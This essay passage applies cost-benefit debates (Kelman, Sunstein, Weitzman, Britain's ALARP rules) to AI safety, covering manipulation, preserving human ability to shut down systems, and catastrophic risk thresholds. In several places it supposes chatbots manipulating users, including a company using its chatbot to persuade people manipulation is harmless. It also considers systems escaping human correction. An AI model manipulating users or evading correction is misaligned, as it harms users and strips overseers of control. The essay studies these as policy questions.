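Kelman treats duties and rights as strong reasons to act, but not absolute ones. When they conflict, people have to deliberate. One of the duties is to make people happier, so costs and benefits still count as one consideration among several.

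His second argument is that the same thing can have two prices, because people usually demand more to give up something they regard as theirs than they would pay to acquire it. A homeowner might want a large sum to let someone block a mountain view, but would pay much less to remove an existing obstruction. The measured benefit of the view therefore depends on whether the homeowner has a right to it, which is often what the analysis was supposed to help decide.

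Suppose that protecting a chatbot's users from manipulation costs $50 per user each year, and that the average user would pay $20 for the protection but would want $120 to give it up. If the company has a right to manipulate people unless they pay it to stop, the benefit is $20 and the protection fails a cost-benefit test. If users have a right not to be manipulated, the benefit is $120 and the protection passes. The result depends on who has the right only when the cost is between $20 and $120.

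The economist Robert Solow replied that the two prices were nothing new, since good textbooks have names for both. But an analyst who knows that both measures exist still may not know which to use, so Solow's reply does not answer Kelman's objection.

Kelman also doubts the data behind the prices. People who take dangerous jobs for extra pay may have few alternatives or an unusual liking for risk, so their choices are a poor guide to what everyone else wants. This is a reason to be cautious about the $10 million value of a statistical life, which depends partly on such wages.

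Kelman's last argument is that putting a price on something can make people value it less. Praise, for example, is worth little if someone has paid for it. Declaring that a thing is not for sale shows that people value it for its own sake, and helps persuade others to do the same. A price, by contrast, leaves the commitment open to reconsideration. If a developer announced that it valued a user's freedom from manipulation at $40 a year, a manager with a manipulative feature worth $45 could ask why the company shouldn't release it. Kelman supports this argument with everyday examples, not experiments, so it shows how pricing could do damage but not how often it does.

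### The economists' replies

The magazine *Regulation* published Kelman's article and printed several responses in its next issue. DeLong, in *Defending Cost-Benefit Analysis* (1981), objected that talk of rights tends to hide who loses when those rights are protected. Kelman had written of the right of asthmatics and elderly people not to suffer for the sake of somewhat higher living standards for everyone else. DeLong asked what would happen if protecting that right put people out of work. Cleaning a city's air might keep one asthmatic from having to leave town but eliminate 1,000 jobs, or it might help 1,000 asthmatics and eliminate one job. The same rights are at stake in both cases, but the choices are morally very different.

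DeLong is right that the numbers matter. Anyone who would make the same decision in both cases is ignoring most of the people affected. But his example contains no prices. A legislator can see the difference by counting asthmatics and jobs, without converting either into dollars. The example is therefore an argument against refusing to count, which Kelman did not recommend. He accepted modest efforts to assess costs and benefits, but objected to government agencies putting dollar prices on things that nobody buys or sells.

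DeLong also found it silly to think that money contaminates specially valued things. He wrote that he might specially value a family relationship, but long-distance rates still affected how often he phoned. This shows that cost can reasonably affect how much people do for something they value, but not that he would end the relationship for a large enough payment. Similarly, a developer can let cost determine how many safety tests it runs without having a price at which it would falsify the results.

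Solow replied in the same issue that Kelman should read "willingness to pay" as "willingness to sacrifice". The relevant cost is the opportunity cost, which need not be in money. In a choice between hospital beds and preventive treatment, both options save lives, so the sacrifice is in lives and money is just a convenient unit. Much AI safety work is like this, because a tester who spends a month looking for one danger can't spend it looking for another. Solow added that textbooks on cost-benefit analysis already allow ethical or political principles to override its results. If practitioners follow those textbooks, they and Kelman disagree mainly about how often the principles should prevail.

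Kelman wanted regulators to deliberate about duties and rights. Three economists at the Federal Trade Commission, Gerard Butters, John Calfee and Pauline Ippolito, raised a harder problem by asking who would do this and on whose behalf. An official could disguise a favour to a special interest, or a personal crusade, as respect for something beyond price. This worry applies at least as much to an AI company, which can announce that its principles are beyond price and then decide in private what they require. A published calculation gives outsiders something to check, but analysts can still hide their preferences in a discount rate or a guess about effectiveness. Sagoff's answer, an open debate and a vote, is better than private deliberation or a private calculation, though it is too slow for most decisions inside a company.

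The three also warned that refusing to calculate can lead to avoidable deaths, because officials may keep funding a programme that saves few people per dollar when another would save many. This is the argument for allocating a safety budget by marginal value. Because both programmes have the same goal, comparing them requires only cost-effectiveness analysis, which Sagoff accepts.

Some economists say that regulators put a price on life whether or not they admit it. If a rule costs $1 billion and saves 100 lives, whoever approves it "in effect" values a life at at least $10 million. Kelman replies that the regulator may have decided without using or even knowing this figure. He is right about how people decide, but the implied figure is still useful for comparing decisions afterwards. If the same regulator recently rejected a rule that would have saved lives at $2 million each, the two decisions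 look inconsistent, and the public should hear why they differed.

The most conciliatory reply came later, in Cookson's *Welfare Economic Dogmas* (1996), which argued that welfare economics, the theory behind cost-benefit analysis, should inform political decisions but not determine them. An analyst estimates how a policy would affect people's welfare and draws attention to costs that politicians might miss. Values unrelated to welfare should be considered separately and explicitly. Cookson added that effects on health and living standards must be among the most important considerations on any plausible view of what matters.

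Railton (1990), in *Benefit-Cost Analysis As A Source Of Information About Welfare*, also wants analysis to inform decisions, so he argues that analysts should report which groups gain, which lose, and how uncertain the estimates are, even though this makes the result less decisive. He also argues that not every policy should have to pass a cost-benefit test. For example, compensation for a past injustice might cost the losers more than it benefits the gainers and still be what the gainers deserve.

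If governments used cost-benefit analysis only in this way, little of Sagoff's objection would remain. A committee considering an AI law could read an estimate of the deaths, sales and delays the law would cause, then argue about consent and rights. Sagoff would still worry that busy politicians might skip the argument and follow the total, and Railton warns of the same temptation.

### Counting moral commitments as willingness to pay

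Unlike Cookson, who considers moral values separately, Posner and Sunstein (2017) argue in *Moral Commitments in Cost-Benefit Analysis* that agencies should include some moral commitments in the calculation. People who suffer when fishing nets kill dolphins lose welfare, and Posner and Sunstein think the best measure of that loss is what those people would pay to protect dolphins. An agency that leaves the loss out treats it as zero, so its rules will be too weak.

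They distinguish people's distress from the moral wrong. If killing dolphins is wrong, it would be wrong even if nobody cared. The amount people would pay to prevent it measures only how the deaths affect the people who care, not how wrong the killing is. Someone who would pay to protect dolphins on principle, but would feel no worse if they died, does not count in this part of the analysis.

The Department of Justice has already done something similar for a rule to reduce rape in American prisons. It used a survey in which members of the public were willing to pay about $310,000 to prevent one rape, along with figures from legal compensation. It concluded that the benefits would exceed the costs if the rule prevented 1,671 of about 209,400 yearly cases of sexual abuse in prison, or 0.8 percent. Posner and Sunstein doubt that $310,000 is accurate, but they think the department was right to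 count the public's concern.

The best argument for the proposal is that an agency can rarely determine from an ideal alone how strict to be. Congress told the Securities and Exchange Commission, which regulates American financial markets, to make companies disclose their use of minerals that finance armed groups in and around Congo. The commission expected its rule to cost companies $3 billion to $4 billion at first. Posner and Sunstein ask whether a slightly more effective rule would have been worth $50 billion, and complain that critics of cost-benefit analysis have no satisfactory answer. A law against manipulative AI would raise the same problem, because people who all support its aim could still disagree about whether developers should run a hundred tests or a million.

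But the proposed measure is unreliable. People answer each survey question as if it were the only one. A survey might find that the average American would pay $5 a year to protect some fish. If surveys about 1,000 other good causes each produced the same figure, the total would be $5,000 a year, which few households would really pay. The $5 a year that Shulman and Thornley imagine Americans paying to protect humanity's long-term future should be treated with the same caution. According to Cookson, existing surveys also can't separate concern for one's own welfare from a judgement about what is right. Posner and Sunstein only suspect that people who would pay to protect a moral commitment usually also suffer when someone violates it.

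Kelman's charge of circularity is weaker against this proposal than it may seem. He objected to deciding whether an act is right by counting the satisfaction people get from doing right. Posner and Sunstein count distress as a harm in itself and leave open whether the act that causes it is wrong. Even someone who sees nothing wrong with killing dolphins can agree that it upsets other people.

The difficulty returns when an agency has to decide whose distress counts. Some people would pay to ban same-sex marriage or contraception. Posner and Sunstein let agencies ignore commitments that conflict with the Constitution or with statutes, and they allow for a further limit that would count commitments only in cases where someone harms others. They would also ignore payments based on factual mistakes, such as groundless fears that genetically modified food is unhealthy. These exclusions are sensible,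 but agencies can't derive them from willingness to pay. They have to make legal and moral judgements first, then apply the calculation to the commitments that remain. A strict welfarist could avoid those judgements by counting all distress, including a bigot's, but few people would accept the resulting policies.

The measure can also fall because manipulation has succeeded. Suppose that 200 million adults would each pay $10 a year to stop AI companies from manipulating anyone, so the public's concern is worth $2 billion a year. A company then uses its chatbot to persuade people that manipulation is harmless. If it convinces everyone, the $2 billion disappears from the analysis even though more people have been manipulated. Kelman's example of the liar without a conscience raises the same problem on a smaller scale. Posner and Sunstein can rightly reply that the moral wrong remains and deserves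 separate attention, but then that separate judgement matters most, and willingness to pay adds only a rough estimate of how upset onlookers are. Such an estimate can help an agency choose how strictly to enforce a commitment that a legislature has already made.

### Three meanings of "not to be priced"

People who say that a commitment should not have a price may mean any of three things.

- **An absolute bar:** no benefit, however large, justifies breaking the commitment. Railton's example is that an agency studying a toxic chemical does not consider saving money by lying to the public about its effects. The agency rules out the lie before any analysis begins.
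- **A value that money cannot measure:** the commitment can give way to something else, but people have to compare the two directly. Keat notes that someone who refuses to name a price for a friendship may mean that its value is of a different kind from the value of things money buys.
- **Extra weight:** the commitment can give way, but only for a benefit much larger than the loss. Railton suggests, as a weaker view of rights, that they mark areas where policymakers are uncomfortable with simple balancing.

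Sagoff's position is closest to the idea that money cannot measure the value, since he wants legislators to decide on the merits and lets them consider cost. Kelman combines that idea with the view that the value deserves extra weight. Neither defends an absolute bar for safety in general, though Kelman's examples suggest that some acts, such as convicting an innocent man, are almost unthinkable. The table applies each meaning to three commitments that an AI developer might make.

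| Commitment | Absolute bar | Value that money cannot measure | Extra weight |
|---|---|---|---|
| Not exposing people to lethal risk without their consent | Release nothing that might kill someone who has not agreed to the risk | Consider the expected deaths and the lack of consent directly, without a dollar total | Go ahead only if the release would save many more lives than it would cost |
| Not manipulating people | Never build a model to manipulate, even for a good cause | Debate each proposed exception without treating sales as compensation | Allow it only for a very large benefit, such as saving a life |
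| Keeping humans able to correct AI systems | Never run a system that people cannot stop or change | Compare the loss of control directly with what people would gain | Give up some control only for a much larger gain |

An absolute bar on imposing lethal risk without consent would forbid far more than dangerous AI, since drivers, factories and hospitals all put strangers at some risk. Railton notes that it is impossible to get everyone's consent to every risk in a modern society, and that a rule requiring it would let a single person block a project or demand a fortune for agreeing. Governments can sometimes proceed without consent and compensate people afterwards, which may be fair for dust from a new railway. But nobody can compensate the dead, and after human extinction nobody would be left to compensate their families. A bar that applied only above a certain level of risk might work,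 but someone would have to choose that level.

Extra weight gives a more usable rule, but someone has to choose the weight. Suppose that releasing a model would save 900 lives on average through better medicine and cause 300 deaths among people who had not agreed to the risk. Ordinary cost-benefit analysis favours release. It still does if each death from an unconsented risk counts double (900 against 600), but not if each counts four times (900 against 1,200). We can't work out whether two or four is correct from what people would pay to avoid the risk, because the weight represents the importance of consent. Railton makes a similar point about justice in general, that learning how much people care about it does not reveal what it requires.

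If money cannot measure the value of consent, the developer has to consider facts that a total of costs and benefits does not show. These include whether the people at risk are also the ones who benefit, whether a legislature they elected has approved the release, and whether the developer could start with volunteers. A trial with volunteers respects consent if the danger comes from using the model, but not if a failure could kill people outside the trial.

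A ban on manipulation is easier to follow because a developer can always decline to train a model to manipulate people, for example by exploiting loneliness or fear, though it may lose sales. But a model trained to be honest may still sometimes manipulate someone, and a developer that could tolerate no such failure could never release anything. So an absolute ban makes sense for what developers deliberately build, but the effort they put into preventing accidental manipulation has to depend partly on cost.

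A ban on manipulation is hardest to defend when manipulation would do great good. Many people would want a chatbot to make a misleading appeal to guilt if that could stop a suicide, and giving manipulation extra weight as a harm, instead of banning it, would allow that exception. The argument for a firm rule is that a model allowed to manipulate people whenever it judges the benefit large enough will sometimes judge badly, and the developer, who sets the model's behaviour for millions of conversations at once, can't check whether each one is a real emergency.

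Manipulation is also hard to price because it changes the wants that analysts use to set prices. Someone whom a chatbot has manipulated into buying an expensive subscription may say they are delighted with it. Their willingness to pay partly results from the manipulation, so analysts can't use it to measure the harm. Asking people beforehand is better, but it raises Kelman's problem of the two prices.

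Human control comes in degrees, so any requirement for it has to specify a minimum. People might approve every action a system takes, review its work once a day, or just be able to shut it down. Requiring approval for every action would make many useful systems pointless. It would be more practical to require that operators can always stop a system and change its behaviour. That could still mean losing important benefits, for instance if a hospital had to give up a system that worked better without interruption.

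The value of keeping control over an AI system is hard to estimate because control is most useful when the estimates are wrong. Suppose a failure that people could not correct would cost $1 trillion, and an analyst thinks the chance of one is 0.1 percent. Keeping the ability to correct the system then seems to be worth up to $1 billion. If the true chance is 5 percent, it is worth up to $50 billion. An analyst who is overconfident that the system is safe will therefore undervalue the control that would limit the damage from that mistake.

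A careful analyst can reply that the 0.1 percent should already include doubts about the model and the analysis. This solves the problem in principle, and it is a good reason not to call the value of control unmeasurable, but in practice the allowance for doubt would be a guess. Putting extra weight on control is a simple way to make that guess cautious, though extra weight alone could still allow control to be lost gradually. Ten small reductions might each bring enough benefit to be justified, and together they might leave nobody able to shut the system down. A fixed minimum prevents this, so an absolute bar on losing the last means of correction seems more reasonable than a bar on every reduction.

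### When two ideals need the same staff

The objection to pricing commitments is easier to maintain when a commitment competes only with profit than when it competes with another commitment. For example, a developer might have 20 engineers who can work either on making a model shut down reliably or on stopping it from manipulating users. The invented figures below show failures per 10,000 tests of each kind.

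| Plan | Failed shutdowns | Manipulative replies |
|---|---|---|
| All 20 engineers on shutdown | 10 | 80 |
| Ten on each, with current tools | 12 | 30 |
| Ten on each, with older tools | 15 | 35 |
| All 20 engineers on manipulation | 40 | 25 |

If the developer treats both commitments as absolute bars on any failure, it can't choose any of these plans. It can respect both by not releasing the model, but then the people the model would have helped go without that help. While the developer waits, it still has to decide which problem the engineers should work on first, and it can't decide that by treating both commitments as absolute.

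The developer could rank its commitments. Keat mentions this possibility, called a lexical ordering, in which people pursue a value only as far as it does not interfere with a higher one. If shutdown ranks first, all 20 engineers must work on it. Compared with the even split, this prevents two failed shutdowns but allows 50 more manipulative replies. The ranking would require the same choice even if it allowed 5,000 more. DeLong's objection about asthmatics and jobs applies here too.

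Someone who thinks money cannot measure either value can still make progress. The plan with older tools is worse in both respects than the even split with current tools, so the developer can reject it without a common scale. That leaves three plans, and the developer can discuss what kinds of failure they involve. A failed shutdown may matter little in a model that answers homework questions but could be a disaster in one that runs a power station. Cost-effectiveness analysis is also useful within each goal, for example to find the cheapest way to reduce manipulative replies to 30.

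Giving the commitments weights produces a definite answer. Let $w$ be the number of manipulative replies that are as bad as one failed shutdown. The total harm from each of the three remaining plans is

$$10w + 80, \qquad 12w + 30, \qquad 40w + 25$$

for all engineers on shutdown, the even split and all engineers on manipulation. The even split is best whenever $w$ is between about 0.18 and 25. People who disagree by a factor of 100 about the relative importance of the two failures could therefore still agree on the plan. They would need to argue about the exact weight only if some of them thought that a failed shutdown was more than 25 times as bad as a manipulative reply, or less than about a fifth as bad.

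None of this requires a dollar value for either ideal, but money matters if the developer considers hiring more engineers. With ten more, it could put 15 on each problem and might improve on both figures for the even split. The money for their salaries would have to come from something else, perhaps security against theft or a lower price for customers. The developer then has to answer Solow's question about what people are willing to sacrifice, and someone who refuses to put a price on safety can answer it by naming what they would give up.

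## Setting risk limits when the probabilities are unknown

Developers can count failed shutdowns and manipulative replies, even if they disagree about how much each one matters, but they can't count AI catastrophes because none has happened. Some people who are willing to compare costs therefore object to relying on expected value, which is the sum of each outcome's value multiplied by its probability. If the probability of catastrophe is a guess, the total is also a guess. They would rather set a limit on the danger first, then compare costs only among the options that stay within it.

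### When the odds are missing

In 1921 the economist Frank Knight distinguished risk, where people can measure the probabilities, from uncertainty, where they can't. The legal scholar Cass Sunstein applies the distinction to regulation in *We simply do not know*. He asks how likely AI is to cause horrific harm in the next 50 years, and sees no basis for choosing among 10, 20, 40 and 60 percent.

Some economists deny that there are cases where the probabilities are unknown. Milton Friedman thought we could treat people as if they gave every conceivable event a probability. Sunstein replies that an observer could also infer probabilities from the choices his two Labradors make about cars and strangers, though this doesn't mean the dogs know the odds.

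A regulator can sometimes make a decision without knowing the probabilities. If a rule costs $100 million and its benefits lie somewhere between $150 million and $5 billion, the regulator should adopt it wherever in that range the true figure falls. Sunstein thinks most regulatory problems are roughly like this, in that people can at least put bounds on the probability. In the corrected version of Jones's spending model, safety spending becomes worthwhile at an extinction risk of about 2.4 percent. Someone who is sure the risk is between 3 and 10 percent can therefore conclude that the spending is worthwhile, but a range of 0.1 to 10 percent is too wide to settle the question.

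Treating every possibility as equally likely doesn't solve the problem, because the probability of disaster then depends on how the possibilities are listed. If the list is "safe" and "disaster", disaster has a probability of one half, but adding "minor accident" to the list lowers it to one third.

### The maximin rule

Maximin is the rule of choosing the option whose worst outcome is least bad, without using probabilities. The invented figures below are for a developer deciding whether to release a system that may be dangerous.

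| Option | Value if the system is safe | Value if it is dangerous | Expected value at a 1% chance of danger | Expected value at a 10% chance of danger |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Release | 100 | −1,000 | 89 | −10 |
| Hold back | 20 | 0 | 19.8 | 18 |

Maximin favours holding back, because the worst outcome is then 0 instead of −1,000. Expected value favours release if the chance of danger is 1 percent and holding back if it is 10 percent, with the switch at about 7.4 percent. A developer that can't tell whether the chance is above or below 7.4 percent can't use expected value to decide. It could still use maximin, but maximin would favour holding back even if the chance of danger were one in a billion.

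The philosopher John Rawls, who used maximin in his theory of justice, thought it suited only situations where people have no reliable probabilities, care very little about gains above what the cautious option guarantees, and could end up with something they can hardly accept if they choose another option. Stephen Gardiner, another philosopher, built a version of the precautionary principle on these conditions and added that the threat must be realistic. His example is a choice between an option that leads to either $100 or getting shot and one that leads to either $50 or a slap on the wrist. With no idea of the odds, few people would risk getting shot for an extra $50.

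AI only partly meets Rawls's condition about gains. In Jones's work on the AI dilemma, even infinite wealth justifies only a small risk of extinction if people who already live well get little from extra consumption. That is close to what Rawls had in mind. But if AI would also halve the death rate, people would care a great deal about what they would give up by holding AI back.

Sunstein (2020), in *Maximin*, calls the rule a terrible idea for regulation in general, because it is likely to make people worse off. He finds it attractive under four conditions:

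- The worst cases are very bad and not improbable.
- They are highly improbable, but so bad that removing them may still be worthwhile in expected value.
- The probabilities have "fat tails", so that very bad outcomes are more likely than merely bad ones.
- Regulators can't assign probabilities at all.

Ordinary cost-benefit analysis may already recommend eliminating the worst cases when they are likely enough or bad enough. Maximin adds to that analysis mainly when the tails are fat or the probabilities are unknown. Even then, Sunstein wants regulators to ask how much worse one option's worst case is than the other's, and what they would lose by avoiding it. Suppose a new technology could bring net benefits of $2 billion a year or a net loss of $10 million. Regulators following maximin would ban it, which seems absurd when a country can easily absorb the loss.

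A society that applied maximin to every danger could also run out of money. If it faced 20 possible catastrophes of unknown probability and spent heavily to remove the first few, it might have nothing left for a serious but lesser hazard with a 90 percent chance of happening. Sunstein cites research on distributing goods in which most people rejected both maximizing the average and putting the worst-off first. They preferred to maximize the average while guaranteeing everyone a minimum. A risk limit similarly rules out the most dangerous options and lets people pursue benefits among the rest.

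### Catastrophe on both sides

Holding back looked safe in the table only because its worst outcome was 0. Suppose the system could also have stopped a natural pandemic that would otherwise do 1,200 units of harm. The worst outcome of holding back is now −1,200, and maximin recommends release. It would do so even if the pandemic were far less likely than a dangerous system, so the result depends on which worst cases the analyst chooses to list.

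Gardiner's requirement that threats be realistic excludes the silliest cases. But calling a threat unrealistic is a rough judgement about its probability, and maximin was meant to work without probabilities. Such judgements can also look wrong later. Sunstein notes that nuclear power and genetically modified crops, which writers once offered as good cases for maximin, now look like outdated examples. Strict rules against modified crops could have deprived very poor people of cheap food.

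Precaution can still be justified despite this objection if the two catastrophes differ in ways that people can recognize without knowing the exact odds. The survivors of a terrible pandemic could still build the AI system they had put off, whereas nobody would be left to correct a mistake that caused extinction. That difference supports more caution about extinction, though it doesn't determine how many pandemic deaths the caution is worth.

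### Weitzman's dismal theorem

Expected value has a different problem even if analysts do assign probabilities. The economist Martin Weitzman showed in *On Modeling and Interpreting the Economics of Catastrophic Climate Change* (2009) that a few standard assumptions can make the expected harm from a catastrophe infinite.

A hypothetical disaster with a 1 percent chance of costing $1 trillion adds $10 billion to the expected loss. If each tenfold increase in harm is only five times less likely, successively worse disasters add $20 billion, then $40 billion, and the total grows without limit. If each tenfold increase is instead 20 times less likely, they add $5 billion, then $2.5 billion, and the total approaches $20 billion. The expected loss therefore depends on how fast the probabilities fall among disasters that nobody has seen.

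Weitzman's contribution was to explain why the probabilities might fall too slowly. If analysts knew exactly how variable future living standards were, they could use a bell curve, whose extremes are so improbable that they hardly matter. But they have to estimate the variability from limited data, and it may be larger than they think. Allowing for that possibility thickens the tail. Let $z$ be the size of the fall in living standards, measured on a logarithmic scale. The probability of a very large fall then shrinks only like $1/z^m$, where $m$ grows with the amount of data. Meanwhile, the value of an extra unit of consumption to people who have become that poor grows like $e^{\eta z}$, where $\eta$ measures their aversion to risk. Multiplying the two and adding up over all large falls gives

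$$\int^{\infty} \frac{e^{\eta z}}{z^{m}}\,dz = \infty$$

More data raises $m$, but the exponential outgrows every power of $z$, so no finite amount of data makes the total finite.

An analyst can remove the infinity by setting a lowest possible living standard, below which people die. Weitzman does this with a parameter $\lambda$, which resembles the value of a statistical life but stands for the value of civilisation, per person, in multiples of yearly consumption. If $\eta$ is 2, his equations imply that people would give up this share of their consumption to remove a probability $q$ of the catastrophe:

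$$\frac{q\lambda}{1+q\lambda}$$

For a 0.5 percent chance, the share is 33 percent if $\lambda$ is 100 and 83 percent if $\lambda$ is 1,000. Weitzman thought $\lambda$ was about 100 for an individual life and presumably much higher for civilisation. The result is now finite, but it still depends mostly on the value of $\lambda$ for civilisation, which no one can measure.

Nordhaus (2010), in *Economic Policy in the Face of Severe Tail Events*, accepted the warning but thought Weitzman had claimed too much. Fat tails produce the infinity only if they are very fat or people are very averse to risk. The assumption behind the theorem also implies that a society would spend $10 trillion to deflect an asteroid however small the chance of its arrival, and no society behaves like that. Nordhaus compared the theorem to a building code that moves houses further from a fault as it plans for rarer earthquakes,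 to 200 metres, then 400, then 1,000, without ever reaching a best distance, although for most real hazards there is one.

His strongest point is that the theorem doesn't include policies. If the worst asteroids are too big to deflect, they may dominate the expected loss and still be irrelevant to how much we should spend on deflection. The same could be true of AI. Jones assumes that half the extinction risk is impossible to remove, and this half gives us no reason to spend anything.

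In 2009 Weitzman listed "runaway computer systems" among half a dozen possible nightmares but considered climate change more worrying. He judged each risk by how much people know that would rule out the worst outcomes. Astronomers have good records of asteroid orbits and past collisions, whereas nobody has records of systems more capable than people, so by that standard AI now deserves more concern than asteroids do. The infinite expected loss in his argument matters less for AI. If the worst outcome is that everyone dies, and this is as bad as the sum of the individual deaths, the loss is finite and the dispute is again about how probable that outcome is.

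### Tolerable risk in British safety law

Engineers and regulators in Britain have a settled way of making decisions about rare disasters. The Health and Safety Executive (HSE), which regulates workplace safety, sorts risks into three regions in its *Guidance on ALARP Decisions in COMAH*. Risks in the top region are unacceptable, and those in the bottom region are broadly acceptable. People may run a risk in the middle region only if they have made it "as low as reasonably practicable", or ALARP. HSE's usual guidelines put the upper boundary at a yearly chance of death of 1 in 1,000 for workers and 1 in 10,000 for the public, and the lower boundary at 1 in a million for both.

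The duty in the middle region comes from a 1949 court case about a coal mine, *Edwards v. National Coal Board*. The owner of a dangerous site must weigh the risk against the money, time and trouble of averting it, and can refuse a measure only if these are in "gross disproportion" to the risk. This means the cost must exceed the benefit multiplied by a disproportion factor, whereas in ordinary cost-benefit analysis it only has to exceed the benefit. HSE has no formula for the factor, but its nuclear inspectors start from up to 3 for risks to workers, 2 for low risks to the public and 10 for high ones.

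HSE's *Cost Benefit Analysis (CBA) checklist* uses 2003 values to work through the case of a chemical plant that will operate for another 25 years and has a 1 in 100,000 chance of exploding each year.

| Harm from an explosion | People | Value per person | Expected harm over 25 years |
|---|---|---|---|
| Death | 20 | £1,336,800 | £6,684 |
| Permanent injury | 40 | £207,200 | £2,072 |
| Serious injury | 100 | £20,500 | £512 |
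| Slight injury | 200 | £300 | £15 |
| Total | | | £9,283 |

Removing the risk is worth only £9,283, because the explosion will almost certainly never happen. With a disproportion factor of 10, the owner may have to spend up to about £93,000. The owner would therefore have to fit a £50,000 valve that removed the risk, even though it would fail an ordinary cost-benefit test by a wide margin. A £200,000 valve is about twice the limit, but that may not be enough to rule it out, because HSE warns that some inputs may be wrong by a factor of three or more. To justify not fitting it, the owner would have to show that the estimates were already cautious.

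The calculation still needs a probability. If the yearly chance of an explosion were 1 in 10,000, the most the owner might have to spend would rise to about £930,000. HSE reduces its dependence on such estimates by starting from good practice, meaning the precautions that competent firms already take. Owners can't use a cost-benefit analysis to justify an intolerable risk, or to avoid those precautions unless they have an alternative that is clearly at least as effective. AI developers have much less established practice to start from, so a regulator that applied this system to AI would have to rely more on uncertain estimates.

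Public concern can also outweigh a low estimate of risk. HSE's *Reducing Risks, Protecting People* (2001) describes how four young people died on a canoeing trip in 1993. Adventure activities had a good safety record overall, but the public wanted providers to meet a very high standard when looking after young people, and the government introduced licences.

The British limits would be severe if applied directly to AI. A 1 percent chance of extinction over ten years, Jones's benchmark, is about 1 in 1,000 a year. That is ten times the upper limit for the public, so the risk would be intolerable whatever the benefit. HSE is stricter still about accidents with many victims, and has treated an accident that kills 50 or more people as intolerable if its yearly chance is above 1 in 5,000. HSE doesn't extend this rule to human extinction, but scaling it in proportion to the number of deaths would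 give a limit of about 1 in 800 billion a year for eight billion people. The risk from asteroids alone would exceed that, since Weitzman puts large impacts at about one in a hundred million years. A limit for AI therefore needs its own justification, and can't simply be a scaled-up rule for chemical plants.

### Proposals and company limits for advanced AI

At a summit in Seoul in May 2024, sixteen AI companies promised to publish thresholds at which severe risks would be intolerable unless reduced. They also promised not to develop or deploy a model if they couldn't keep its risks below those thresholds. The commitments used terms from safety regulation, but each company could set its own thresholds.

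Later that year, Leonie Koessler, Jonas Schuett and Markus Anderljung compared two kinds of threshold. A risk threshold limits the probability of a given harm, for instance by capping how much a model may raise the chance of a billion-dollar cyberattack. A capability threshold limits what a model can do before its developer must add protections. They considered risk thresholds more principled but harder to check. They advised choosing a tolerable risk first, working out which capabilities would exceed it, and relying mainly on tests of those capabilities. They also thought that regulators should ultimately choose the tolerable level.

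An invented example shows why the conversion is hard. Suppose 200 people a year try to build a biological weapon, and a model raises each one's chance of success from 1 in a million to 1 in 100,000. The yearly chance of an attack rises from 0.02 percent to about 0.2 percent, which is above a limit of 0.1 percent. If only 50 people try, the chance with the model is 0.05 percent, which is below the limit. A capability test would give the same result in both cases, so the developer's guess about the number of attackers determines whether the model is safe enough to release.

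Company frameworks mostly use capability thresholds. OpenAI's framework of April 2025 rates a model "High" if it could amplify existing routes to severe harm and "Critical" if it could open unprecedented new ones. Severe harm means the death or grave injury of thousands of people, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. A High model needs safeguards before release, and a Critical one needs them during development too. In its framework of February 2025, Meta said it would stop developing a model that would uniquely enable a catastrophe if the company couldn't reduce the risk. Neither framework sets a maximum acceptable probability of severe harm.

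The European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI, published in July 2025, doesn't supply a number either. It names four risks that signatories must assess: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; loss of control; cyberattacks; and harmful manipulation. For each risk, the company defines measurable tiers based on what a model can do and explains which tiers it considers acceptable. It must leave a margin for error and may go ahead only if it judges the risks acceptable. This is stricter than a voluntary pledge because the company has to justify its tiers to a regulator. But the company still proposes the limit and may later ask to change it.

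Some thresholds in AI law determine which developers a law covers, not how much risk is acceptable. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (Bommasani, Singer and colleagues, 2025) discusses thresholds of this kind based on computing power or number of users. A developer above such a threshold may have to publish information or report accidents.

*Legal and Policy Approaches to Mitigate Catastrophic Harms from AI* (Romanosky, Treyger and Alhajjar, 2026) surveyed 24 American experts in early 2025. They rated binding limits, such as mandatory safety standards and government restrictions, among the least promising measures, and preferred voluntary standards and rewards for finding and disclosing risks. The ratings combined desirability with feasibility, so they are partly a forecast about American politics and don't show that a binding limit would fail if a legislature adopted one.

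### What people learn by waiting

When a mistake would be permanent and better information is coming, waiting has a value of its own, which economists call option value. Both sides of the AI debate use this argument, one to delay the technology until people understand its dangers and the other to delay regulation until people understand what needs regulating.

In *Regulating Transformative Technologies* (2024), Daron Acemoglu and Todd Lensman modelled the case for delaying a new technology that raises growth but may turn out to be harmful. In their model, some of the harm is irreversible and society learns about the danger over time, so the best plan is to adopt the technology slowly at first and faster later. If the possible harm grows with the technology's productivity, a more powerful technology should be adopted more slowly.

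Joshua Gans reached a different conclusion in a 2024 paper by changing the assumption about how regulators learn of AI's harms. If they discover harms only by watching people use AI, slow adoption also slows learning. Faster adoption can then be better, especially if people can later reverse it.

An invented example shows that the two results are compatible. A system has a 10 percent chance of being dangerous. Full release brings 100 units of benefit if the system is safe and does 500 units of harm if it is dangerous. Waiting a year reduces the benefit from 100 units to 90. During that year the developer could do research or run a trial with 5 percent of users.

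| Plan | Expected value |
|---|---|
| Full release now | 40 |
| Wait a year, and research reveals whether the system is dangerous | 81 |
| Wait a year and learn nothing, then release | 31 |
| Run a trial that reveals the danger and does 5% of the full harm | 79 |
| Run a trial in which a dangerous system does the full harm anyway | 31 |

Waiting is worthwhile only if we learn something from it. A trial is nearly as good as research when it keeps the damage small, which is plausible for bad medical advice or biased hiring. But a trial is worse than immediate release if a single copy of the system can do all the damage, as in an irreversible loss of control. Whether Gans's argument applies therefore depends on the kind of harm, and a government could sensibly encourage wide use of one system while delaying another.

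The International Center for Law & Economics (ICLE) applied option value to regulation in comments to the White House science office. It recommends "strategic forbearance", which means enforcing existing laws on fraud, discrimination and product safety while collecting evidence, and writing AI-specific rules only when the evidence shows they are needed. Its model is a 2004 law on commercial spaceflight. Congress barred the Federal Aviation Administration from issuing passenger safety regulations until 2023 unless a serious incident occurred. Companies had to tell passengers about the risks and get their written consent, and the agency still licensed launches, investigated accidents and protected the general public. ICLE credits the law with helping to create an industry of reusable rockets and private space stations.

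The precedent supports forbearance for some uses of AI but fits catastrophic risk badly. Space passengers knew the danger and agreed to it, while the rules still protected people on the ground. A crash would also have killed only a few people, and the agency would have learned from it. If the first serious AI incident could be a catastrophe, waiting for it is a poor way to learn. Bommasani and colleagues argue that evidence should include modelling, adversarial testing and the history of other technologies as well as observed harms. A government that accepted such evidence could still wait for information without having to wait until people were harmed.

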